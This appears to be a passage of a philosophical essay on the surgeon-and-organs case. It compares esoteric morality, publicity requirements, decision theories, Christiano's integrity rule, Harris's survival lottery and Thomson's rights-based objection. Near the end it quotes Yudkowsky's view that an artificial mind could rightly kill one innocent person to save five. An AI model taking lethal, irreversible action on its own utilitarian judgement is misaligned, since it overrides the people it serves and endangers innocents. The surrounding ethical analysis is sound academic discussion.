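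Sidgwick thinks that in actual societies, where most people aren't utilitarians, an act that it would be wrong to recommend even in private may be right if the person doing it can reasonably expect perfect secrecy. He also saw that this view, which philosophers call esoteric morality, does harm once people hear of it. Disapproval can discourage only the wrongs that people know about, and most people are already inclined to hide theirs. A doctrine that approved of some hidden acts would encourage this concealment, which would damage people's habits of truthfulness. He concludes that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

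All these harms are effects of people hearing the doctrine, so CDT counts them. In the city where surgeons wrote textbooks defending secret killing, the books frightened patients, so a surgeon who follows CDT should have kept her views out of print. But once the textbooks are on sale, sparing today's traveller won't make anyone forget them, so on CDT she should kill him. A surgeon who follows TDT can't treat the textbooks as settled.

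Sidgwick published his own view in a book that anyone could buy. He might have defended this by citing one of the book's footnotes, where he observes that people accept disturbing opinions in books but would condemn them if they heard them in a public speech.

### The patient on the operating table

De Lazari-Radek and Singer, in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), defend Sidgwick's view and apply it to a surgeon. She is about to perform a delicate brain operation on a patient whose organs would save four others, and nobody would have reason to suspect her if the patient died. They agree that a consequentialist must accept that killing the patient is right. They think the killing seems unacceptable because it is one of the rare acts that are right only if the agent can expect perfect secrecy, and because nobody should recommend it to others.

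*Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013), the paper's Polish version, explains that this verdict assumes a surgeon who knows that nobody will find out and who is disciplined enough not to go on to riskier killings after succeeding once. Real surgeons know neither of these things. It is therefore probably better to tell them, in private as well as in public, that no doctor should ever consider killing a patient who wants to live. Any other advice would encourage doctors' tendency to arrogance and could frighten patients away.

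Another of their examples shows how such secrets can fail without a leak. A soldier with two small children has deserted, and the penalty is life imprisonment. The general quietly gives him duties behind the lines and has the records destroyed. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think this may be right, although the army would fight less well if everyone knew that fathers could desert without punishment. But other fathers who knew the general was soft-hearted might guess what he would do, and desert without hearing of this case. A general who followed TDT would have to take these fathers into account.

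Singer's readers have made this kind of inference about him. In a debate, he recommended giving about 10% of income to the poor, far less than his early work had demanded. His opponent, Bryan Caplan, argued in *Singer and the Noble Lie* that Singer was almost certainly feigning moderation for the greater good, citing the paper's defence of secrecy and its verdict on the surgeon. In a later interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, which Caplan reprinted in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, Singer agreed that promoting 10% would be an example of esoteric morality if it raised more money than a stricter standard, but said that he hadn't endorsed the figure in recent years. Similarly, a surgeon known to agree with the paper couldn't reassure her patients by promising never to kill them, because they would expect her to promise this whether or not she meant it.

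Walker also asked whether a society could have too many consequentialists, since people who knew that others made secret exceptions might stop trusting them. Singer replied that if nearly everyone were utilitarian, people could trust each other to do the most good. If a friend didn't turn up as promised, they would want him to be wherever he was more useful. Sidgwick, too, expected the paradoxes to vanish in such a society. Presumably its patients would still go to surgeons who harvested organs, and the killings wouldn't need to be secret.

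### Hooker's demand for publicity

Brad Hooker, a rule consequentialist, rejects Sidgwick's proposal as paternalistic duplicity, which he thinks would be wrong even if it maximised the good. In *Publicity in morality* (2010), he defends a publicity requirement on moral rules, an idea now mostly associated with John Rawls. The rules must be suitable for public knowledge, for teaching to children, and for justifying oneself to others. A rule that lets surgeons kill whenever they are sure of secrecy fails this test, because patients who knew the rule would stay away. The critic can't change this result by stipulating that nobody will infer how one particular surgeon decides, because the test is about what would happen if everyone knew the rule.

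De Lazari-Radek and Singer object that morality need not, by definition, be a public code. An anthropologist may describe a society's morality as a shared code, but someone deciding what to do can still ask whether she ought to follow it. They accept that moral judgements must be universalisable, so the surgeon has to agree that anyone else in relevantly similar circumstances, including the secrecy, may do the same.

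De Lazari-Radek and Singer also argue that Hooker's own theory sometimes requires secrecy. Hooker imagines a genius among a million people who can understand only very simple rules, and he thinks the genius should follow the same rules as everyone else unless this would lead to disaster. De Lazari-Radek and Singer imagine that all these people are soldiers, and that their country can survive only if its troops never leave their posts without orders. The genius sees correctly that his unit's resistance is hopeless, and he runs. Hooker had suggested, in reply to another critic, that a soldier might not have to stay if staying would be disastrous for him. A television crew then asks the genius why he left. If he tells the truth, other soldiers will start making exceptions for themselves and the country may fall. The rule about preventing disasters therefore seems to require him to lie.

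Hooker could answer that a public rule can permit a secret act, since everyone might accept a rule that allows lying to save the country even if they never learn of this particular lie. This answer doesn't justify secret organ harvesting, though, because a rule allowing it would itself frighten patients.

Defenders of the publicity requirement would also have to address blame. As Hooker points out, act consequentialism assesses blaming and punishing by their consequences too, so it can imply that the surgeon acts rightly and that other people should punish her for it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can accept this, as Smart did when he imagined people condemning his broken promise. A rule consequentialist may wonder what "right" still means if the surgeon should also teach the rule against killing, feel guilty for breaking it and support the punishment of anyone else who does. Act consequentialists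 can answer that killing the patient leaves more people alive. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, distinguishes three versions of the requirement and argues that the usual arguments for them fail.

### A firm rule for a fallible surgeon

Many consequentialists judge acts as Sidgwick did but don't want the surgeon to make that judgement at the operating table. Two-level theories, of which R. M. Hare's is the best known, hold that consequences determine which act is right but that people should usually decide by simpler rules. A perfectly secret killing may therefore be right, although a good surgeon would have trained herself never to consider it.

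The main reason for a firm rule against killing is that surgeons will sometimes misjudge secrecy. Suppose that surgeons feel certain of secrecy in 100 cases but are wrong in one, and that a thousand people die because they avoid hospitals after the exposure. If the surgeons harvest in all 100 cases, they save a net 400 lives and lose 1,000. The rule would therefore save 600 more lives than trusting their judgement.

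Consequentialists can argue that a surgeon should follow a firm rule against killing patients because she has little chance of doing better by making exceptions. She has plenty of experience of ordinary operations but probably none of secretly killing travellers, so she can't check how reliable her confidence is in such a case. She may also be biased, since five successful transplants would help her career and people easily persuade themselves that what benefits them is for the best. A firm rule gives her a reason to keep looking for another way to save the five, whereas she may stop looking if she already has permission to kill.

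None of this requires patients to infer anything. The rule is worthwhile even if *q* is zero, as long as surgeons sometimes mistake a risky killing for a safe one. That is a practical advantage over TDT, because it is easier to believe that surgeons are overconfident than that patients can tell what surgeons are thinking.

However, anyone who gives the two-level reply must concede the critic's main point. The critic stipulated that the surgeon knows the killing would stay secret. If she does know this, the usual reason for distrusting her judgement doesn't apply, and by the theory's own standard she does wrong by letting the five die. Her defenders can say that following the rule was reasonable because surgeons who are mistaken feel just as sure as she does. But this defends her training or her character and doesn't answer the critic's question about the killing.

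The reply also depends on how firmly she holds the rule. If she treats it as a useful shortcut, she will set it aside when a case seems convincing enough, and she will sometimes be wrong. Patients may notice that she holds the rule only as a shortcut. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people find it easier to trust someone who abhors lying than someone who avoids it to protect their reputation.

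### Choosing as if everyone knew

Paul Christiano proposes a different adjustment in *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016). He compares the consequences of his options in the usual way, but pretends that picking an option would cause everyone to know that he is the kind of person who picks it. If he is considering passing on a friend's secret, he imagines that she had known he would, in which case she would probably never have told him. He counts this against passing it on even though he has already heard the secret, because he decides as if he didn't yet know whether she would tell him.

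In the worked example, the rule amounts to setting *q* at 1, whereas TDT uses its actual value. The surgeons should therefore refrain under both if *q* is above 0.1, but only under the rule if it is below. The disagreement is large for a lone surgeon, whose *q* may be nearer 0.01.

TDT and Christiano's rule also differ on the case of a sheriff who can prevent a riot by framing an innocent man. TDT probably favours framing him, but under Christiano's rule the sheriff has to imagine a mob that knows he frames people and may not believe the verdict.

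Christiano knows that his future choices don't change what people already think, but he argues that pretending they do gives roughly the right answer. People's expectations of him come entirely from their experience of him and of people like him, his reputation, their reasoning about what he would do, and their reading of his character. Each of these gives him some reason to behave well, either because his choice affects it or, since he follows UDT, because his choice is correlated with it. Replacing them all with one imaginary influence should therefore lead to much the same decision.

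The last step is doubtful because, although every expectation has a source, a different decision wouldn't have changed every source. The patients whose fear came from a film, for example, would still have been afraid. If 90% of what a patient expects would be the same whatever the surgeon decided, treating all of it as dependent on her decision exaggerates the link tenfold. Christiano calls the rule an approximation and doesn't apply it everywhere. If he and a friend had to think of the same number between 1 and 20, he wouldn't assume that picking 17 would make the friend know he was the kind of person who picks 17.

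He has a better argument for cases where discovery is merely unlikely. He expects Alice to react about ten times as strongly to catching Bob behaving badly if her chance of detecting it was 5% rather than 50%. She needs a harsher response to deter Bob, she has fewer other observations of how he behaves when he thinks he is safe, and people treat cheating that is unlikely to be caught as better evidence of someone's real character. Bob's expected penalty is therefore about the same in both cases.

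The same could be true of exposed killings. If the public knows that one killing in 250 comes to light, it will take a single exposure to mean about 250 killings. If only one in 2,500 comes to light, it will suspect about 2,500. As long as deaths from avoiding hospitals rise in proportion to the number of suspected killings, better concealment doesn't reduce the expected harm. But once everyone is avoiding hospitals, a worse scandal can't keep more people away. People may also have no idea how many killings go undetected. In either case, better concealment does reduce the expected harm.

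In a comment six years later, Christiano still endorsed the rule but had become more sympathetic to moral intuitions that don't rest on consequences. He thought his earlier attempts to justify all of them by their consequences had involved some "motivated cognition and philosophical error".

### If a patient asks

A reader of *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* suggested that honesty could replace timeless decision theory. The surgeon would be a utilitarian with one additional duty, to be honest about the moral decisions she would make. If a patient asked whether she would ever kill someone for his organs and she couldn't confidently say no, the results would be very bad, so she must be someone who can truthfully say no.

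Under Christiano's rule, the surgeon pretends that patients know how she decides, whereas this duty would let them find out. If patients asked, a surgeon who would harvest would have to admit it, and if they believed her, *q* would be close to 1. A causal decision theorist can count this effect too, because her answer causes their fear. Sidgwick's secretive utilitarian would lie when asked and go on killing.

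But she might sincerely say that she would never do it and then change her mind when she meets five patients. The reader therefore added that honesty must include keeping promises, except in unforeseen circumstances, so that her answer would commit her.

A duty not to lie leaves the surgeon free to kill if no patient asks about her views, and patients rarely ask. Requiring her to announce her views unprompted would prevent this, but it would be far more demanding than ordinary honesty. The duty not to lie also has to hold when lying would save more lives, so a surgeon who accepts it is no longer a pure consequentialist. A critic could reasonably ask why someone who accepts a firm duty not to lie to patients won't accept one not to kill them.

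### Three versions of the secret

In the table, "secrecy doubtful" means the killing might be discovered. In the middle column, the killing and the pattern are certain to stay secret, but patients can work out how surgeons decide. In the last column, the surgeon knows that nobody will discover or infer anything. All entries assume that many patients would avoid hospitals if they expected harvesting.

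| Approach | Secrecy doubtful | Act secret, procedure inferable | Nothing inferable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act consequentialism with CDT | Refrain if exposure would cost more lives than harvesting saves, on average | Harvest | Harvest |
| Two-level theory | Refrain | Refrain, although killing may be the right act | Refrain, although killing is the right act |
| Publicity requirement | Refrain | Refrain | Refrain |
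| Christiano's integrity rule | Refrain | Refrain | Refrain |
| Honesty about one's decisions | Refrain if patients would ask | Refrain if patients would ask | Harvest, since nobody asks |
| TDT | Refrain if exposure and inference together would cost more lives than harvesting saves, on average | Refrain if *q* is high enough | Harvest |

The first row is the position of Sidgwick, de Lazari-Radek and Singer if consequences include only what an act causes. Someone who shares their view of what is good could accept TDT and hold the position in the bottom row instead, since esoteric morality doesn't settle which decision theory to use.

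The integrity rule's entry in the last column needs a qualification, because Christiano calls such a case extremely special. Nobody can observe the act, read the agent's character or know anything about how the agent reasons. He expects the best behaviour to change rapidly if any of these conditions is slightly relaxed. He adopts full integrity partly because a simple rule is easier to follow than a calculation of when to break it, and he describes this as sacrificing a tiny bit of value to help the people around him. But each time the surgeon follows the rule, five patients die and one person is spared, a net loss of four lives.

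## Is the patients' fear the right reason not to kill the traveller?

A surgeon who follows TDT spares the traveller because patients would otherwise avoid hospitals. Many people would say that this is the wrong reason, and that she should spare him because of what she would be doing to him if she killed him. In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) raises this objection against consequentialists who expect the killing to come to light. She calls the idea that secrets always come out "a piece of quite extraordinary optimism", but grants it for the sake of argument. Patients would then mistrust their doctors and skip check-ups, and some would die of undiagnosed cancers. Even so, she argues, consequentialism would correctly imply that the surgeon may not operate, but for the wrong reason.

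Thomson wrote about fear caused by a killing, twenty years before TDT, but her point applies equally to fear that patients reach by inference. In the surgeon's calculation, the traveller's death counts as one against five, so only the effects on other people can tip the result towards sparing him.

Some patients may stay away because they believe that no one has the right to kill them for their organs. The surgeon then spares the traveller because her patients hold a view that her own values don't include.

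### A law that nobody can avoid

Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, tested orthonormal's argument in the comments under *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*. He proposed a hypothetical law that would let police openly kill anyone whose organs would save five others. The police would find these people through genetic screening records, so avoiding hospitals would protect nobody. Yvain thought the post was true and important, but the law seemed to him to keep most of what makes the original case creepy. He therefore doubted that people avoiding hospitals was the main problem.

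Everyone knows about the law, so *q* is at its maximum of 1. But unlike in the transplant case, people gain nothing by staying away from doctors, so their knowledge need not lead to any deaths. If the police kill 50 people a year and save 250, the net gain is 200 lives, and someone who follows TDT and values only lives should support the law unless it does harm in some other way.

Most of the replies looked for other harms. A government with this power could get rid of anyone it disliked if it could find five matching patients. People would also have a reason to ruin their own organs, and one reader suggested they might infect themselves with HIV. These harms could easily outweigh the gain. In a country of ten million, the law would do more harm than good if one person in 10,000 died each year from trying to become useless as a donor.

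Another reader thought Yvain had added a new source of unease, because people have good reason to fear a government that can decide who lives. A law allowing volunteers to die to save several others would disturb that reader much less. The reader also argued that a government dependent on popular support shouldn't enforce a policy that horrifies voters, because they would vote the government out at the next election. If they had seen the policy coming, they would never have elected that government, just as the driver leaves behind a hitchhiker who won't pay.

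Yvain agreed that he shouldn't have mentioned the government. He changed the case to a doctor who walks around town, recognises compatible people by sight and kills them at home. Someone answered that people would then hide from doctors or kill them first. In the next version, an incorruptible and infallible machine chose whom to kill. This would prevent bribery and abuse of power, but people would still have reason to ruin their organs, and some would live in fear. One critic pointed out that keeping the machine secret would solve both of these problems. That would turn the open law back into a secret practice, and the critic thought that a world where people could secretly build such machines would still be a bad place.

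Two replies didn't depend on finding more deaths. One was that people deeply value autonomy, which another reader thought was much closer to the real objection. The other was that consequentialism will sometimes conflict with common-sense morality, and that people usually come to see such conflicts as moral progress. Its author didn't think this particular law had good consequences. But someone who counts only lives has to support the law if its side effects are small enough, as was recognized by the reader who would vote for it once people judged risks better.

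### The survival lottery

John Harris, in *The Survival Lottery* (1975), had already defended an open scheme of this kind. In his example, Y will die without a new heart and Z without new lungs, and a healthy man, A, could supply both. Y and Z agree that killing the innocent is wrong, but they point out that they are innocent too. They argue that if the doctors could save them both by killing A and choose not to, the doctors will have killed them.

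They therefore propose giving everybody a lottery number. When at least two patients need transplants and natural deaths have not supplied the organs, a computer picks a suitable donor at random, and the doctors kill him. People who have destroyed their organs by smoking or drinking can't benefit.

Suppose that 2,500 people a year die for want of an organ in a country of ten million, and that each donor can save five of them. The lottery would kill 500 people and save all 2,500. The average person's yearly risk of dying either way would fall from one in 4,000 to one in 20,000. (These figures are invented, but Harris also expects everyone's chance of reaching old age to improve.)

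The rules in this country are public, so nobody has to infer anything, and avoiding doctors makes nobody safer. A surgeon who follows TDT therefore has only the scheme's other side effects to weigh against the lives it saves. If those side effects are small, she should operate on whomever the computer picks, even if he begs her not to.

Harris thinks these fears might be small. A person's chance of being selected by the lottery could be lower than their chance of dying on the roads, which worries few people. He admits that seizing unwilling donors would be distressing, and that only a long period of education or propaganda might overcome people's abhorrence. But deaths from organ failure are distressing too, and there would be fewer of them. He also admits that an unscrupulous programmer could misuse the lottery.

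Harris finds self-defence the most promising objection. If I may kill A to save two people, somebody else may kill me to save two others, and most of us don't accept that we have to give up our lives whenever that would save more people. Harris replies that Y and Z have a right to defend themselves too.

Others objected that the lottery aims at a death. Harris (1978) quotes J. G. Hanink's argument that Y and Z can't have A killed without intentionally seeking his death, whereas a doctor who fails to save them need not seek theirs. Harris had already replied in his original article that Y and Z want A's organs, not his death, and would be delighted if artificial ones worked as well. This is true, but taking out a man's heart kills him, so a plan to take it is hardly separate from a plan to kill him.

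A third objection is that donors should come from among the dying, for example by having the five patients play Russian roulette. Harris answers on behalf of Y and Z that this would treat the sick as a class whose lives matter less. Under the lottery the patients would no longer be doomed, so their dying now is not a reason to choose them.

Singer (1977), in *Utility and the Survival Lottery*, agrees with Harris about killing and suggests making the scheme voluntary, like a mutual benefit society. He still rejects it on utilitarian grounds. A member who loves rich food could eat what he likes, because a healthier person would supply his next heart. The society could exclude everyone who contributed to their own illness, but it would then have to investigate sugar, eggs, driving habits and stressful jobs. Or it could regulate nearly everything its members did, which Singer imagines would create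 a black market in foods such as cake. If it did neither, he expects that people's health would deteriorate until the lottery caused more deaths than it prevented.

He doesn't estimate how much worse their health would have to become. If each donor saves five people, organ failure would have to become five times as common before the lottery killed as many people as organ failure did without it. With two patients per donor, as in Harris's example, it would have to double. A smaller decline in health might be enough to cancel the lottery's benefit, since unhealthy living also causes deaths that transplants can't prevent.

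Singer also co-wrote, with de Lazari-Radek, the later defence of secretly killing a patient on the operating table. The two positions are consistent, because a killing that nobody knows about can't tempt anybody to overeat. But this means that openness, which lets people accept or reject the practice, counts against it only because it changes what they eat. Someone who objects to what happens to the donor would find that a strange reason to oppose the practice.

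Harris imagines a planet where everybody accepts the lottery, and where a man who runs away when his number comes up counts as a murderer. He thinks we could respect its morality. In a footnote, orthonormal describes much the same world, one where patients truly don't mind, and admits to having no idea what our intuitions should imply there. This matters because the post gives no other reason for the surgeon to refrain once patients stop minding.

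### What the surgeon does to him

A consequentialist could try to give the traveller more weight by counting the killing itself as bad, in addition to the death. *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* allows this, because it recommends combining a good decision theory with whatever you truly value. Thomson similarly considers whether the surgeon's battery and theft of body parts might be bad enough to outweigh four extra lives.

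Thomson then changes the history of the case so that five villains have each poisoned one of the patients. If the surgeon doesn't operate, there will have been five murders, and if he does, there will be one killing with a good motive. The sum now favours operating. But a patient's need is equally urgent whether nature or a villain caused it, so she thinks the answer should be the same as before.

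The consequentialist might reply that only future killings count, since the poisoners have already acted. Thomson's next case avoids this reply because all the killings in it are still to come. The Mafia will kill five patients who are recovering well unless the surgeon cuts up the young man, whose organs nobody needs. Giving in would mean fewer killings, but Thomson thinks the surgeon plainly shouldn't do it.

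TDT can give the surgeon a reason to refuse the Mafia's threats. If the Mafia can predict that she would refuse, they have little reason to threaten her, just as a blackmailer has little reason to approach someone who won't pay. But if they would make the threat regardless, under TDT she should give in. Even when she refuses, her reason is to discourage threats, so the young man is again safe only because of what someone else can predict.

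Thomson's own explanation, in *The Trolley Problem*, is that ["Rights trump utilities."] Killing someone infringes his right to life. The fact that five others will live shows only that the total is better, which isn't enough to justify infringing the right. Kamm (2024) explains the related idea of a side constraint, which has priority over the greater good rather than merely weighing against it, so we may produce the greater good only in ways that respect the constraint.

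If the young man has such a right, it doesn't weaken when nobody can discover the killing or infer how the surgeon decides. The surgeon must spare him whatever the value of *q*, and the ethics students should likewise have spared the homeless man they killed. Rights also explain why a voluntary lottery seems so much better than a compulsory one that saves equally many lives. People can waive their rights, but Thomson's young man refused when he was asked to.

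One of orthonormal's readers suggested calling the organ law a tax. Ordinary taxes probably kill some people, for instance by pushing a worker into a more dangerous job to make up the lost income, and we accept these deaths because we can't identify the victims. Someone replied that a state can spread a tax across everybody, by taking a tenth of each income, but can't divide a death that way. A defender of rights could add that the tax doesn't raise money through the worker's death, whereas the organ law works only by taking the donor's body.

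However, Thomson doubts that the right to life alone explains why the surgeon may not operate. She thinks a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, even though this kills that person and probably infringes their right to life. Her explanation is that the bystander shifts an existing threat onto fewer people, and does so by turning a trolley, which would wrong nobody if the trolley happened to miss. Operating wouldn't shift the five patients' organ failure onto the young man, and cutting him open after he has refused would wrong him even if he survived.

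Thomson admits that she is unsure why morality should make an exception for redirecting threats and for nothing else. According to *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, she later decided that she had been wrong to reject Foot's simpler solution. The explanation based on rights is therefore less secure than the verdict it is meant to explain, which Thomson treats as a fact that any moral theory has to fit.

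### Feelings from a world where people get caught

Consequentialists can question this evidence. People learned to feel horror at such killings in a world where killers often get caught and those who feel sure of secrecy are often mistaken, so the horror won't disappear when a philosopher stipulates that nobody will ever know. In another footnote to *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*, orthonormal suggests that morality feels like a set of fixed rules because such rules are much more reliable than explicit reasoning for anyone who isn't already an excellent consequentialist. Harris also wonders whether we would remain confident in our intuitions if we saw a society where everyone accepted the lottery and it saved many lives.

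A reader in the thread quoted Yudkowsky's related answer to the trolley problem. He wrote that in a society of artificial minds that power couldn't corrupt, it would be right for one of them to kill one innocent person to save five. He refused to apply this to himself, because a human could never be certain enough that the situation was as described.

These arguments weaken the intuition as evidence about perfectly secret killings, since we would probably feel the same horror whether or not such killings were wrong. They are less effective against our intuitions about the open law and the lottery, where we don't have to imagine a secret. We have other reasons to doubt those intuitions, since we have never lived under either system and our fear of governments may distort our judgement.

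The footbridge case also suggests that the feeling isn't mainly about what frightened people would do. If the law allowed people to push strangers in front of runaway trolleys, hardly anyone's life would change, because such emergencies are rare and keeping off footbridges is easy. Yet everyone Thomson asked said that pushing the man is wrong. A consequentialist can answer that we have a general aversion to assaulting people, which is useful overall and affects our judgement even where it does no good. Its usefulness may well explain how we came to have the aversion, but we are still averse to what the attacker does to his victim.

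The objection that TDT gives the wrong reason fails against TDT itself. TDT is a method for choosing given one's values, and someone who accepts a strict constraint against killing can follow it in every other decision. The objection does succeed against the claim that TDT, combined with a count of lives, explains why killing the traveller is wrong. On that account, the traveller would have no grounds for complaint if patients didn't mind or couldn't infer what surgeons do. Some consequentialists will accept this, because they think a killing that saves five people and harms nobody else needs no further justification. But the ordinary conviction that the surgeon would wrong the traveller needs support from something other than TDT.
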